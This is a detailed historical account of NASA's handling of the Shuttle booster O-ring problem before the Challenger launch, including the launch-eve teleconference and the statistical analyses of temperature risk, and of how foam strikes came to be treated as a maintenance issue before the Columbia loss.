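On 2 July 1985 Mulloy told the Level I review for 51-F about the nozzle joint from 51-B, whose primary O-ring had never sealed. He presented the problem as "closed" because technicians would now leak-test nozzle joints at 200 psi. Marshall's problem report lists a launch constraint for the same problem, dated 10 July, on 51-F and later flights. Mulloy said he imposed it so that each review would have to address the problem until it was resolved.

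At the booster reviews, a quality representative listed the constraints still open. Wear gave Mulloy the reasons for flying, Mulloy accepted them, and Wear's office initialed the problem report. "You put it on and you take it off," Rogers said, and Mulloy agreed. Mulloy lifted the O-ring constraint for six consecutive flights (51-F, 51-I, 51-J, 61-A, 61-B and 61-C).

Mulloy could point to a case in which he had refused to let the Shuttle fly. After STS-8 in 1983, engineers found excessive erosion of the booster nozzle itself, and some people thought STS-9 could fly with the nozzles already fitted. Mulloy disagreed, and NASA rolled the Shuttle back from the pad, replaced a booster segment and delayed the launch by about two months. He could then show that the cause of the damage was absent from the new nozzle, as Marshall's 1980 rule on constraints required.

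He thought the 200 psi test did the same for the O-rings. But 51-G had flown on 17 June with its nozzle joints tested at 200 psi, and gas got past the primary ring in both. The secondary rings were undamaged, so this was much milder than 51-B, but the higher test pressure had not kept gas from passing the primary rings. Technicians had not yet taken 51-G's nozzles apart when the 51-F reviews began. The Commission could not find any mention of the 51-G damage in later readiness reviews either.

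Marshall had not reported the constraint to Level II, so the readiness reviews were the next place senior managers might have heard of it. Sally Ride asked Mulloy whether he had ever reported at the higher reviews that he had waived a constraint. He said no, but that he was sure Marshall had addressed the recurring concern. The Commission found neither the constraint nor a waiver of it in any readiness briefing. Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's motor project, said at the May hearing that he was learning of the constraint for the first time, although Thiokol's letters cited the number of the report that contained it.

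The launch constraint, NASA's strongest warning, was therefore useful mainly to people who already knew about the seals. When Wear could not say how many other constraints his project had waived, Ride told him, "I hope the answer is one."

### The August 1985 briefing

Level I did receive one detailed account of the problem, in a briefing it had requested, held on 19 August 1985. Thiokol and Marshall managers called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" and urged a reduction in joint rotation "as soon as possible", but found it "safe to continue flying existing design" under the test and assembly conditions. They did not mention launch temperature in the conclusions or recommendations. Mulloy remembered "maybe one short reference" to it in the whole presentation.

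A joint with a poor backup can be safe if its primary seal is reliable, and the managers argued that the primary ring "should not erode through". But they also said that if it leaked because of "erosion or lack of sealing", the secondary ring might not hold. They had learned less than two months earlier that a primary ring in a nozzle joint could fail to seal at all.

The Commission found that the O-ring history presented at the August briefing was "sufficiently detailed to require corrective action prior to the next flight". Mission 51-I flew eight days later with the existing joint design.

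Mulloy also used the briefing to answer an order from 1984. After the 41-C review that year, Hans Mark, NASA's deputy administrator, had ordered a formal review of how the joints were sealed. Marshall then gave Thiokol until 30 May 1984 to identify the cause of the erosion, decide whether it was acceptable and define any changes. Thiokol sent a plan that month, but in March 1985 Marshall staff were still complaining that it had not produced data on how the leak test affected the putty. The August briefing became the final response, and Mulloy then asked to close the action. He could argue that the order had called for a review rather than a new joint, but the redesigned joint was still more than two years away.

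### Closing the record

Marshall's Problem Assessment System had separate reports on erosion in the nozzle joint and the field joint, and only the nozzle-joint report carried the launch constraint. In a December 1985 teleconference, Marshall asked Thiokol to close old problems, particularly those open for six months or more. Brian Russell of Thiokol understood that the request came from James Kingsbury, Marshall's director of science and engineering. Kingsbury had told Mulloy in September that the seals needed "priority attention".

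In a memo dated 6 December, Russell gave McDonald 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems, including plans for future tests. McDonald sent the closure request to Wear on 10 December and noted that Thiokol would not fully resolve the problem for some time. When Rogers asked Russell why he had proposed closing a problem that he was still trying to fix, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it."

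Commission member Robert Rummel concluded that somebody "doesn't want to be bothered with flight-by-flight reviews". Russell objected that he had asked to remove the problem only from a monthly list, and that the readiness reviews would still cover it. Roger Boisjoly, who had warned in July that NASA could lose a flight, agreed with Russell and called the closure "a simple matter of bookkeeping", since the seal task force and the readiness reviews were already tracking the problem. Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, said that tracking it in three places wasted people's time.

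This defense depended on the other two channels, and both were weak. Ebeling had opened his 1 October report on the task force with "HELP!" and complained that others were delaying the task force "by every possible means". By December the team had run one hot-gas test and found that the test chamber probably needed a new design. On 11 December, the day after McDonald's letter, the Level I readiness review for 61-C recorded "No 61-B flight anomalies", although gas had eroded primary rings in both of 61-B's nozzle joints and got past one of them. Joseph Sutter, another commissioner, preferred duplication and asked, "Why not leave it there and have everybody get bugged by it?"

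Marshall's system recorded "contractor closure received" on 18 December. On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, staff entered on both reports that the "problem is considered closed". Mulloy and Wear testified that they had rejected Thiokol's request and that the people who ran the system had made the entry by mistake. The entry has no signature from their project, which supports their account, but Wear had never answered McDonald's letter. Wear had written to Thiokol on 24 December that "our closure record is very poor", with 20 problems open. He told the Commission that he had wanted the problems solved.

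Mulloy and Wear blamed the same error for the constraint's absence from the 51-L reviews. They said the quality staff did not flag the problem because their system showed it as closed. The dates cast some doubt on this. The last Marshall board for 51-L met on 13 January and Level I met on the 15th, but staff did not make the final closure entry until the 23rd. The explanation works only if the quality staff had already treated Thiokol's request as a closure. They may have, since the problem report dates the constraint's closure to 18 December.

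The clerical error probably did not change the outcome. Mulloy said he still considered the constraint in force and had in effect waived it for 51-L, although there is no record of a seventh waiver. David Acheson, another commissioner, suggested that the 200 psi test would have settled the matter anyway, and Mulloy agreed.

### What the last reviews recorded

The table, drawn from the Commission's appendix, compares the damage from earlier flights with its description at Level I.

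| Level I review | Damage on the earlier flight | Description in the review |
|---|---|---|
| 51-E, 21 February 1985 | 51-C: gas past primary rings in two field joints | "acceptable risk" |
| 51-F, 2 July 1985 | 51-B: a nozzle primary ring never sealed, and its secondary eroded | "closed" |
| 51-J, 26 September 1985 | 51-I: a nozzle ring eroded in two places | "within experience base" |
| 61-B, 18 November 1985 | 61-A: a nozzle ring eroded, and gas past primary rings in two field joints | nozzle erosion "within previously accepted experience" |
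| 61-C, 11 December 1985 | 61-B: erosion in both nozzle joints, and gas past one primary ring | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |
| 51-L, 15 January 1986 | 61-C: slight erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint, not yet discovered | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" |

The description quoted from the 61-B review left out the field joints, although 61-A was the first flight since 51-C on which gas had got past the primary O-rings in those joints. At the last review, "no anomalies" meant only that nobody had yet inspected 61-C's joints. Mulloy recalled that technicians took them apart two or three days before the L-1 meeting on 25 January. He said he reported the erosion at that meeting, but the Commission found no technical issue in the record of the meeting.

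When Rogers asked Mulloy whom he had told about the seals, Mulloy said, "Everyone, sir." His answer was defensible for 1984 and 1985, when Level I heard about erosion at several reviews and at the August briefing. The Presidential Commission rejected his answer for 51-L because it found no mention of the O-rings in "several inches of paper" from that flight's reviews.

After examining the booster briefings for every flight, the Commission identified five trends:

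- Reviewers did not consider O-ring erosion when it first occurred.
- When the problem grew worse after 41-B, Thiokol and Marshall accepted it early and did little research.
- Later reviews were cursory and often dismissed erosion as "acceptable" or "allowable", because managers believed that it was within earlier experience.
- Thiokol and Marshall kept relying on the secondary ring long after NASA had declared that it was not a dependable backup.
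- In 1985 the review process did not inform Levels I and II of the concern about temperature or of the launch constraint.

The Commission accused NASA of minimizing the joint problems in its briefings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later attributed the loss of information to the organization's structure rather than to concealment. The fifth trend is a partial excuse for headquarters, because Level I did not know about the constraint or the cold-weather warning. But from August 1985 Level I did know that the field joint lacked a good backup, and it let the Shuttle keep flying.

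## The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol tried to stop the launch of 51-L, and by 11 p.m. their own managers had overruled them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the evening from testimony. The witnesses mostly agreed about what happened but disagreed about what NASA had asked the engineers to prove. All times are Eastern.

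### The first calls

At about 1 p.m., after crosswinds had stopped that day's launch, Lawrence Wear of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center asked a Thiokol manager whether the low temperatures in the forecast concerned the company, given what it had said after 51-C. The manager phoned the plant in Utah, where Robert Ebeling met with Roger Boisjoly, Arnold Thompson and other engineers for an hour. Ebeling recalled that they were "very adamant" in their concern because the forecast was far below the temperatures in their data and those for which the motor was qualified.

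Ebeling then phoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy. McDonald obtained a forecast of 22°F at about 6 a.m. and 26°F at the planned launch time of 9:38. He told staff at the plant to involve Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, because he wanted "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

Thiokol and Marshall held a first teleconference at 5:45 p.m. Thiokol's staff thought the launch should wait until at least noon. Judson Lovingood heard a recommendation to delay, but Stanley Reinartz, his superior in Marshall's Shuttle office, heard only "questions and issues". Lovingood suggested including William Lucas, Marshall's director, in the next call and preparing to inform Level II. At about 6:30 he told Reinartz that NASA should not launch if Thiokol persisted, and that Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager, should have some warning. Reinartz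 and Lawrence Mulloy went to Lucas's motel room at about 7 and told him of Thiokol's concern. Reinartz did not recall telling Lucas that Lovingood had suggested he join the call.

### The case against a cold launch

The second teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. and connected 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol had faxed about 14 charts, some handwritten. Lund presented the conclusion not to fly with O-rings colder than 53°F. That was the temperature Thiokol had calculated for the rings on 51-C, the coldest flight so far.

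Boisjoly argued that the rings might not seal in time. Cold hardens rubber and thickens grease, so he expected the primary ring to move more slowly. He compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Gas would have longer to get past, and the joint might open too far for the secondary ring to take over. He had accepted flights in normal weather because tests indicated that the secondary ring could hold during the first 170 milliseconds. He feared that in the cold, sealing would take longer than that.

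He had two main pieces of evidence. The first was soot that had blackened the grease in two of 51-C's field joints. The second was a bench test that Thiokol ran in early 1985, after that flight. Engineers squeezed an O-ring between two plates, then moved the plates apart at roughly the speed and distance of the joint's opening. According to the Presidential Commission, the ring kept contact with the plates at 100°F and lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

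Each piece of evidence had a weakness. Somebody on the call pointed out that 61-A had launched at 75°F and also had soot behind its primary rings. Boisjoly, who had inspected the hardware, answered that 51-C had far more soot and that it was much darker.

The bench test result was too pessimistic if taken literally. A ring at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, which was too slow to follow a joint that opened in about 0.6 seconds, yet joints had sealed at that temperature. The test measured only how well the rubber sprang back, without the gas pressure that helps push a ring into place. Thiokol also had not tested below 50°F. Boisjoly said that he and Thompson had been trying to get more data on this since October.

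The proposed limit of 53°F was also hard to defend. It was the temperature of the coldest launch so far, but that launch had produced the worst soot in any field joint, so it did not show that 53°F was safe. Lund said the concern was with the unknown, because Thiokol did not know how much further below that temperature it could go. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base".

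### Thiokol changes its recommendation

Mulloy asked Joseph Kilminster, who managed the booster program at Thiokol, for his recommendation. Kilminster followed his engineers' advice and declined to recommend a launch.

Mulloy then objected on two grounds. First, NASA had been flying on the stated basis that the joint had a single dependable seal, and he did not think the new data changed this. Second, in two tests with cold gas at 30°F, an O-ring had sealed under the motor's rate of pressure rise before the joint would have opened. Sally Ride later established that these tests used a full-size ring and groove in a smaller fixture, not an actual joint.

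Mulloy's second objection was to the rule itself. NASA had no launch commit criterion (a formal limit that can stop a countdown) for joint temperature, and Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. With a 53°F limit, NASA might be unable to launch until April. Witnesses remembered him saying this more sharply. Mulloy acknowledged that he might have used some of the words they recalled, but believed only the people with him at Kennedy had heard them.

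George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled". Boisjoly and McDonald thought he meant by the recommendation, but Hardy later said he meant by Thiokol's interpretation of some of the data. He also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer privately, and Thiokol muted its line for about half an hour. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both gave up when they saw they were persuading no one. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, cited tests in which a ring with 0.125 inch cut out of it had still sealed. He said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, then decided to recommend launch.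 Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favor of it.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the reasons for launching. He said that the temperature data were inconclusive, that the primary ring could survive three times the worst earlier erosion, and that the secondary ring was in position and would seal if the primary ring did not. The factor of three was correct for the erosion on 51-C but not for the deeper erosion on STS-2. The last reason relied on a backup ring that NASA had officially stopped counting on in 1982, and it assumed that this ring would still seal in time, which Boisjoly had questioned.

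Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly had already lost the argument in Utah and accepted that managers had the right to decide. Lucas and Hardy later said they would not have supported the launch had they known the engineers still opposed it. They had no direct way to know, because both ends had muted their lines during the caucus, but Hardy had heard the engineers' full case beforehand.

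While the line was muted, McDonald argued with Mulloy and Reinartz at Kennedy. He understood that Thiokol had qualified the motor for temperatures of 40 to 90°F. He could see why NASA might dispute a limit of 53°F, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because that much propellant would hardly cool even after several hours at 100 below zero. He warned that he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

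### What Levels I and II heard

Reinartz testified that he had decided not to raise the matter with Level II. At about 11:30 p.m. he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich because rough seas had forced back the booster recovery ships and NASA might lose the parachutes. They also talked briefly about ice on the pad. Mulloy did not mention the two hours he had just spent discussing whether the boosters would seal.

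Mulloy told the Commission that the seals were a Level III matter that Level III had settled. The launch violated no commit criterion and needed no waiver. Weather in the recovery area had only an advisory limit, but that gave Mulloy a formal reason to call about the parachutes and not about the O-rings. Aldrich disagreed, saying that the program's requirements obliged project managers to bring critical problems to Level II, and through him to Level I.

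Mulloy said he had reported to his superiors, Reinartz that night and Lucas at about 5 a.m., but Lucas was outside the chain that approved launches. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the Commission, said that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. Aldrich, Jesse Moore at Level I and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said after the accident that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known.

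### Ice on the launch pad

NASA had left water running on the pad overnight to keep the pipes from freezing, and the wind and cold turned it into thick ice on the launch tower. Rockwell International, which built the orbiter, had about an hour to prepare its advice for a Mission Management Team meeting at 9 a.m. Rocco Petrone, the head of Rockwell's Shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it was unsafe to launch. He worried that ice could strike the tiles that protected the orbiter from heat.

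Rockwell's warning about the ice became weaker on its way to NASA. Robert Glaysher, a Rockwell vice president, testified that he told the meeting that "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich remembered Glaysher refusing to give unqualified approval because the ice added a small risk that nobody could quantify, but did not remember him asking to stop the launch. NASA's engineers had calculated that ice falling from the tower would miss the orbiter even in a 15-knot wind, and every NASA manager Aldrich polled recommended launch.

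The Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous but considered the decision to launch questionable. It wrote that NASA "appeared to be requiring a contractor to prove that it was not safe". It determined that the ice did not cause the accident.

The ice inspection team had used an infrared instrument to measure surface temperatures of about 25°F on the left booster and about 8°F near the bottom of the right one. The team did not report the readings because no launch commit criterion covered surface temperature. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m. with its booster joints at about 31°F, and hot gas leaked through a field joint in one booster. The Shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven crew members died.

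### The flights missing from the comparison

The soot on 61-A was the most effective reply to Boisjoly, and it worked because people were looking only at flights with damage. The Presidential Commission found that managers had compared the temperatures of those flights alone, which ran from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. According to *Examples and applications*, a chapter in an online statistics text, people left out the undamaged flights because they thought those flights held no information about temperature.

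Calculating how often damage occurs at each temperature requires counting the undamaged flights too. The Commission found O-ring distress, defined as erosion, blow-by or excessive heating, on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below.

The comparison is slightly weaker than it looks, judging by the flight list in the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* (1988). The 20 warm flights include STS-4, whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them, so the figure should be 3 of 19. The count also covers only the field joints. With the nozzle joints included, 10 of the 19 warm flights had some distress. Of the four cold cases, 41-C had only a heat mark in its field joint, and on 61-C a ring had lost only 0.004 inch. Ground firings at 40, 45 and 49°F had produced no damage, though engineers had packed the putty by hand in those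 tests.

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used logistic regression to estimate how the probability of O-ring damage changed with temperature, based on the 23 earlier flights with recovered boosters. They found strong evidence that cold increased the damage. They estimated at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F, and about 2 percent if NASA had waited for 60°F.

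The 1988 analysis took a similar approach and set out each step. It used this model for the probability *p* that the primary ring in a given field joint would erode:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 7.8 − 0.17*t* + 0.0024*s*

Here *t* is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit and *s* is the leak-test pressure in psi. Each degree of cooling raises the odds of erosion by about 19 percent. With a 200 psi leak test, the probability is about 3 percent at 70°F, 33 percent at 53°F and 95 percent at 31°F. In the model, temperature accounted for almost all the variation, and the leak test had no significant effect on field joints. The committee thought the lack of effect curious, given the Commission's findings about that test.

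Erosion alone does not destroy a Shuttle, so the committee multiplied several probabilities:

| Event in one field joint at 31°F | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Primary ring erodes | 0.95 | the model above |
| Gas also passes the primary ring | 0.292 | 7 of 24 eroded rings |
| Secondary ring then erodes | 0.286 | 2 of 7 cases |
| Eroded secondary ring fails | unknown | no earlier failures |

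If the unknown probability was one in four, the chance that at least one of the six field joints would fail was about 11 percent, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 1 to 12 percent. The model treated the joints as independent, and the 2 in 7 figure counted the heated secondary ring on 51-C as eroded.

The main limitation is extrapolation, since no flight had launched below 53°F. The committee's 90 percent interval for the probability of erosion at 31°F ran from 0.5 to 1, and it presented the calculation only as an illustration of a method. These data do not show that the joint was bound to fail. A decision maker who received the 13 percent estimate on 27 January would have learned that the flight would probably succeed, but that the risk was far too high to accept.

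### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the visual presentation of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* that Thiokol's engineers were at fault for not using more convincing graphics. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues contested the charge in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (1996) and published an updated version in 2002. Boisjoly was answering criticism of his own work. Part of their argument was about when it is fair to hold people morally responsible.

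Tufte has a point about flight 61-A. When someone cited its soot as evidence against a temperature effect, a plot of every flight would have been a better reply than Boisjoly's description of how black the grease was. The engineers had the launch history, and the calculation is simple once someone thinks of it.

A chart of seal damage against temperature probably would not have changed the decision to launch. Marshall had known since February 1985 that Thiokol associated cold with gas passing the seals, and had still called the condition acceptable. The chart would have shown that erosion was more likely in the cold, but it would not have refuted NASA's earlier judgment that erosion was tolerable.

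The engineers instead feared that the primary ring would seal too late and that the secondary ring would then be unable to seal at all. No field joint had failed that way on a past flight. The plot could have strengthened the case for treating 31°F as unknown territory, but Lund had already made that argument without it.

### Who had to prove what

In the standard story, the engineers saw the danger and failed to persuade NASA. *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics* calls this story "engineering folklore". The dispute is about what NASA required to be persuaded.

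Lund and Boisjoly said the burden of proof had reversed. Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its motor was ready. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Since nobody could prove that the motor would fail, he changed his vote. He said he did not notice the reversal until days later. Feynman pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that the joints would fail, because five of the six did not.

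The Presidential Commission shared much of this view. Its explicit finding about the burden of proof concerned Rockwell and the ice, but it also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. Mason had reason to say this, since otherwise he would have had to admit giving in to a customer.

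Diane Vaughan interprets the evening differently, explaining the launch as part of a longer process by which NASA came to accept the joint. In her account, Marshall's managers attacked the contractor's analysis and demanded numbers, as they did at every review. Thiokol's engineers accepted the same standard and knew that their case fell short of it. Hardy testified that he thought the discussion was like many earlier ones about flight readiness, which supports her account. Boisjoly was also asked for figures and conceded that he had none. Marshall also cited two gas tests at 30°F as evidence that the ring would work in the cold.

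These readings conflict less than they seem to, because the effect of demanding data depends on which claim the data must support. Almost nobody had data on the joint below 53°F. That was a reason to wait if Thiokol had to show that the motor was ready, but a reason to fly if it had to show that the motor was not ready. Marshall could therefore reverse the burden of proof without anyone intending it, by applying its usual rigor to a recommendation against launch. This fits Lund's failure to notice the reversal.

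McDonald's question about the 40°F limit is the best evidence that the burden of proof had shifted. He asked what qualified the motor to fly in that cold, a normal question for a readiness review. Mulloy answered with the temperature of the propellant, which was almost no help in judging the seals. Only the people in the room at Kennedy heard this exchange. At the time, Thiokol's managers in Utah were deciding whether their engineers had proved their case.

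## How foam strikes were reclassified as a maintenance problem

NASA redesigned the booster joint after the Challenger accident, and the Shuttle returned to flight in September 1988. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) counts 87 missions between then and the loss of Columbia. Debris hit the orbiter on each mission, and most of it was probably insulating foam from the external tank.

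The Shuttle's external tank held liquid hydrogen at −423°F and liquid oxygen at −297°F. Without foam insulation, the propellants would have boiled, and ice would have formed on the tank and could have hit the orbiter at launch. Machines sprayed on most of the foam in a layer an inch or two thick. Workers built up thicker pieces by hand, including the two bipod ramps, which covered the fittings where a pair of struts joined the tank to the orbiter.

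By the time Columbia lifted off on mission STS-107 on 16 January 2003, NASA's managers regarded foam strikes as a repair job for the technicians who prepared orbiters between flights. About 82 seconds after liftoff, foam from the left bipod ramp hit the front edge of the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), hot air entered the breach made by the foam when Columbia returned on 1 February, and melted the wing's aluminum structure until the orbiter broke up. All seven crew members died.

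### A rule that no flight met

NASA's original specification required a Shuttle that shed no debris that could endanger the crew or delay preparations for the next flight. Another rule allowed only insulation that wore away normally in the heat of ascent to come off the tank's critical zone. Because no sizable debris was supposed to hit the orbiter, its heat shield had to withstand only 0.006 foot-pounds of impact energy, about that of a one-ounce weight dropped an inch. The heat shield consisted mainly of tiles, with panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard composite, along the front edges of the wings.

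The first flight, STS-1 in April 1981, broke the rule. Debris damaged so many tiles that technicians replaced more than 300. Engineers later said they would have had difficulty clearing Columbia to fly if they had expected so much debris. Five years later Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle program manager, told the commission investigating Challenger that large pieces of foam had damaged an orbiter's underside. He cited the case as an example of good risk management because the orbiter's builder had been conservative about how much damage was acceptable.

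The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that, over the whole program, orbiters came back with an average of 143 gouges in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across. NASA had pictures of the tank from 79 of the 113 missions. They showed missing foam on 65 missions and no loss on eight, and were inconclusive for the other six.

The worst damage before 2003 came on STS-27R in December 1988, when debris hit Atlantis about 85 seconds after launch. Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the orbiter with a camera on its robotic arm. The commander, Robert Gibson, later said Atlantis looked as if it had been "blasted by a shotgun". Inspectors counted 707 hits after landing, 298 of them over an inch. One tile was missing, but a thick aluminum plate happened to be behind it. Gibson told the Board that hot gas might have burned through without the plate.

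The debris on STS-27R was insulation from the nose of a booster, not foam from the tank. NASA changed that material before the next flight, which dealt with one source of debris. The team that reviewed the damage had also recommended that NASA look for ways to eliminate debris or limit the harm it could do. It observed that the program's attention to tile damage varied with the severity of the damage, and that better records would make trends easier to follow. The Board found that NASA did not improve its monitoring of the damage.

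### "In-family", "accepted risk" and "turnaround"

For years NASA classed foam losses as in-flight anomalies, which it had to solve or show to be harmless before the next launch. The weakness was that managers could accept repairing the damage as a solution. After a 19-by-12-inch piece of the left bipod ramp came off on STS-7 in 1983, the orbiter's managers closed the anomaly because technicians had repaired the tiles. The certification papers for the next flight did not mention fixing the foam.

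The table lists the seven known foam losses from the left bipod ramp, compiled from the Board's account. NASA overlooked two of them until 2003, when the Board asked for a review of all the pictures.

| Flight | Foam lost from the ramp | How NASA classified it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 × 12 inches | anomaly, closed after tile repairs |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | part of a gap up to 28 inches wide | anomaly, closed after engineers made vent holes |
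| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 × 10 inches | two anomalies, closed with different labels |
| STS-52, October 1992 | 8 × 4 inches | overlooked |
| STS-62, March 1994 | 1 × 3 inches | overlooked |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 4 × 5 × 12 inches | "action", not an anomaly |
| STS-107, January 2003 | about 20 × 10 × 6 inches | anomaly |

Five of these flights were Columbia's, which the Board attributed to better photographic coverage after first suspecting that NASA had missed a pattern. Columbia carried a camera that photographed the tank after separation, and most other orbiters lacked one in the early years. NASA had pictures of the ramp from 26 of Columbia's 28 flights but from only 14 of Discovery's 30. Across the fleet, the left ramp lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10 percent. Nobody ever saw a loss from the right ramp, which a pipe partly shielded from the airflow.

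NASA used its terms loosely, as its handling of STS-50 shows. The orbiter returned with the largest area of tile damage in Shuttle history up to that time, a gouge 9 inches long and half an inch deep. The integration office at Johnson closed its anomaly as an "accepted flight risk", while the tank project at Marshall closed its own as "not considered a flight or safety issue".

Under NASA's definitions, an accepted risk was a threat that the program understood, could not completely eliminate and considered unlikely to recur. "No safety-of-flight issue" meant a threat that the program understood and that posed no danger. Foam loss fitted neither definition. Engineers thought trapped gas was pushing the foam off, so they made vent holes to release it, but the foam kept coming off and later tests cast doubt on that explanation.

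An "in-family" problem was supposed to be one that somebody understood, but managers could also approve the label for a departure from limits that had happened before. In 1993 they closed foam anomalies from two flights as "in-family" and "within experience base", terms much like those Lawrence Mulloy had used for O-ring damage.

The word "turnaround", which came into use in 1990, referred to preparing an orbiter for its next flight, so a turnaround issue was one that took time and money to repair. After STS-35 in December 1990, the tank project closed a foam anomaly as "not a safety-of-flight concern". In early 1992, STS-45 became the first mission to launch with a foam-loss anomaly still open.

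STS-45 should have raised a different concern, because it returned with two gouges in a carbon panel on the right wing. NASA closed the anomaly as "unexplained" but "most likely orbital debris". Laboratory tests later found fragments of steel, aluminum and titanium in the panel but did not identify their source. The case was evidence that debris could damage the front edge of a wing, although it did not involve foam.

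NASA tried to reduce foam loss. After STS-87 returned in November 1997 with 109 hits larger than an inch, engineers traced much of the damage to a new gas used to make the sprayed foam, which NASA had adopted to cut its use of ozone-depleting chemicals. They thinned and vented the foam over nine flights, then closed the anomaly because the loss had fallen to an "acceptable level". The Board noted that these changes only returned foam loss to its earlier rate. The new gas does not explain the bipod losses, because workers sprayed that foam by hand and still used the old gas for it.

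In 1990 an outside study by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck suggested a better use for the damage records. They estimated that failed tiles would destroy an orbiter about once in 1,000 missions, with debris responsible for about 40 percent of that risk. They also found that 15 percent of the tile area accounted for 85 percent of the risk, so the number of hits was a poor measure of safety without their locations. NASA praised the work, but the Board thought the agency never fully used the findings. The study covered the tiles but not the carbon panels.

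### STS-112 and the review for STS-113

On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds after Atlantis launched on STS-112, foam from the left bipod ramp hit the ring that attached a booster to the tank and tore a hole 4 inches wide and 3 inches deep in the ring's insulation. The specialists who examined launch photographs recommended that NASA classify the foam loss as an in-flight anomaly.

The Program Requirements Control Board, chaired by Shuttle program manager Ron Dittemore, rejected the recommendation and instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix. No known foam loss from the bipod had received this weaker label before. Unlike an anomaly, which had to be resolved before the next launch, an action had only a due date. The board set that date at 5 December, although STS-113 was due to launch on 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after the planned return of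 STS-107, so NASA would fly two missions before it had an answer.

Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented the case for flying at the STS-113 flight readiness review on 31 October. He said that the ramp's design and manufacturing process had not changed for many flights, and that the workers who made it each had more than 20 years' experience. He also said that foam had never caused "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights. He put the probability of another loss at "no higher/no lower than previous flights" and concluded that the tank was safe to fly with "no added risk".

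The Board called this rationale "seriously flawed". The design had changed, beginning with the 76th tank. Even if it hadn't, a design that had already shed foam was likely to do so again. The workers' experience did not rule out defects either. According to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, the investigators found no negligence in how workers applied the foam, but they cut open three ramps and found hidden defects. Smelser's statement about probability was true, but it meant the next flight was as likely to lose foam as earlier ones.

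NASA's headquarters safety office told the same review there was a 99 percent probability that foam would not come off the same area again. The office based this figure on the 61 flights since the previous known loss. It left out the three earlier known losses and assumed the right ramp, which had never shed foam, was as likely to shed it as the left. One loss among the 122 ramps on 61 tanks is a rate of 0.8 percent, which would account for the 99 percent figure. The Board's rate for the left ramp, based on flights with usable pictures, was about 12 times as high.

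At the review, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, questioned the tank project's reasoning, and the participants agreed to call foam loss an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight" issue. The new label acknowledged some danger, but they still signed the certificate for STS-113 without asking for any change to the tank. No one updated the hazard report on debris, because NASA had no procedure that required a new hazard analysis after an anomaly.

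Even the corrected label had little lasting effect, and by January managers treated the review as having found that foam was no threat to a flight. The Board's report is similarly inconsistent. It says in one passage that the review settled on "accepted risk" and in another that the review's charts presented foam as "not a safety-of-flight" issue.

The next review cleared STS-107 to fly, and its papers contain no discussion of the foam loss on STS-112. Program rules required discussion of anomalies but not of actions. The Board thought managers should have raised the loss anyway, because the action on it was still open and its due date had slipped. STS-113 provided no further evidence because it launched at night and NASA obtained no pictures of the tank.

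### The date for Node 2

An anomaly on STS-112 could have delayed STS-113, and the program had little time to spare. NASA had promised to launch Node 2, which would complete the planned American core of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA had adopted the plan in 2001 to regain the confidence of the White House and Congress. The Shuttle program's budget had also lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade.

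The date was realistic when managers approved it, but technical problems grounded the whole fleet in the summer of 2002, and Discovery was out of service for maintenance. Columbia had never been equipped to fly to the station, so managers planned to refit it immediately after STS-107. NASA needed to launch ten flights in less than 16 months. STS-113 also had to bring home a station crew before the crew exceeded its 180-day limit in orbit.

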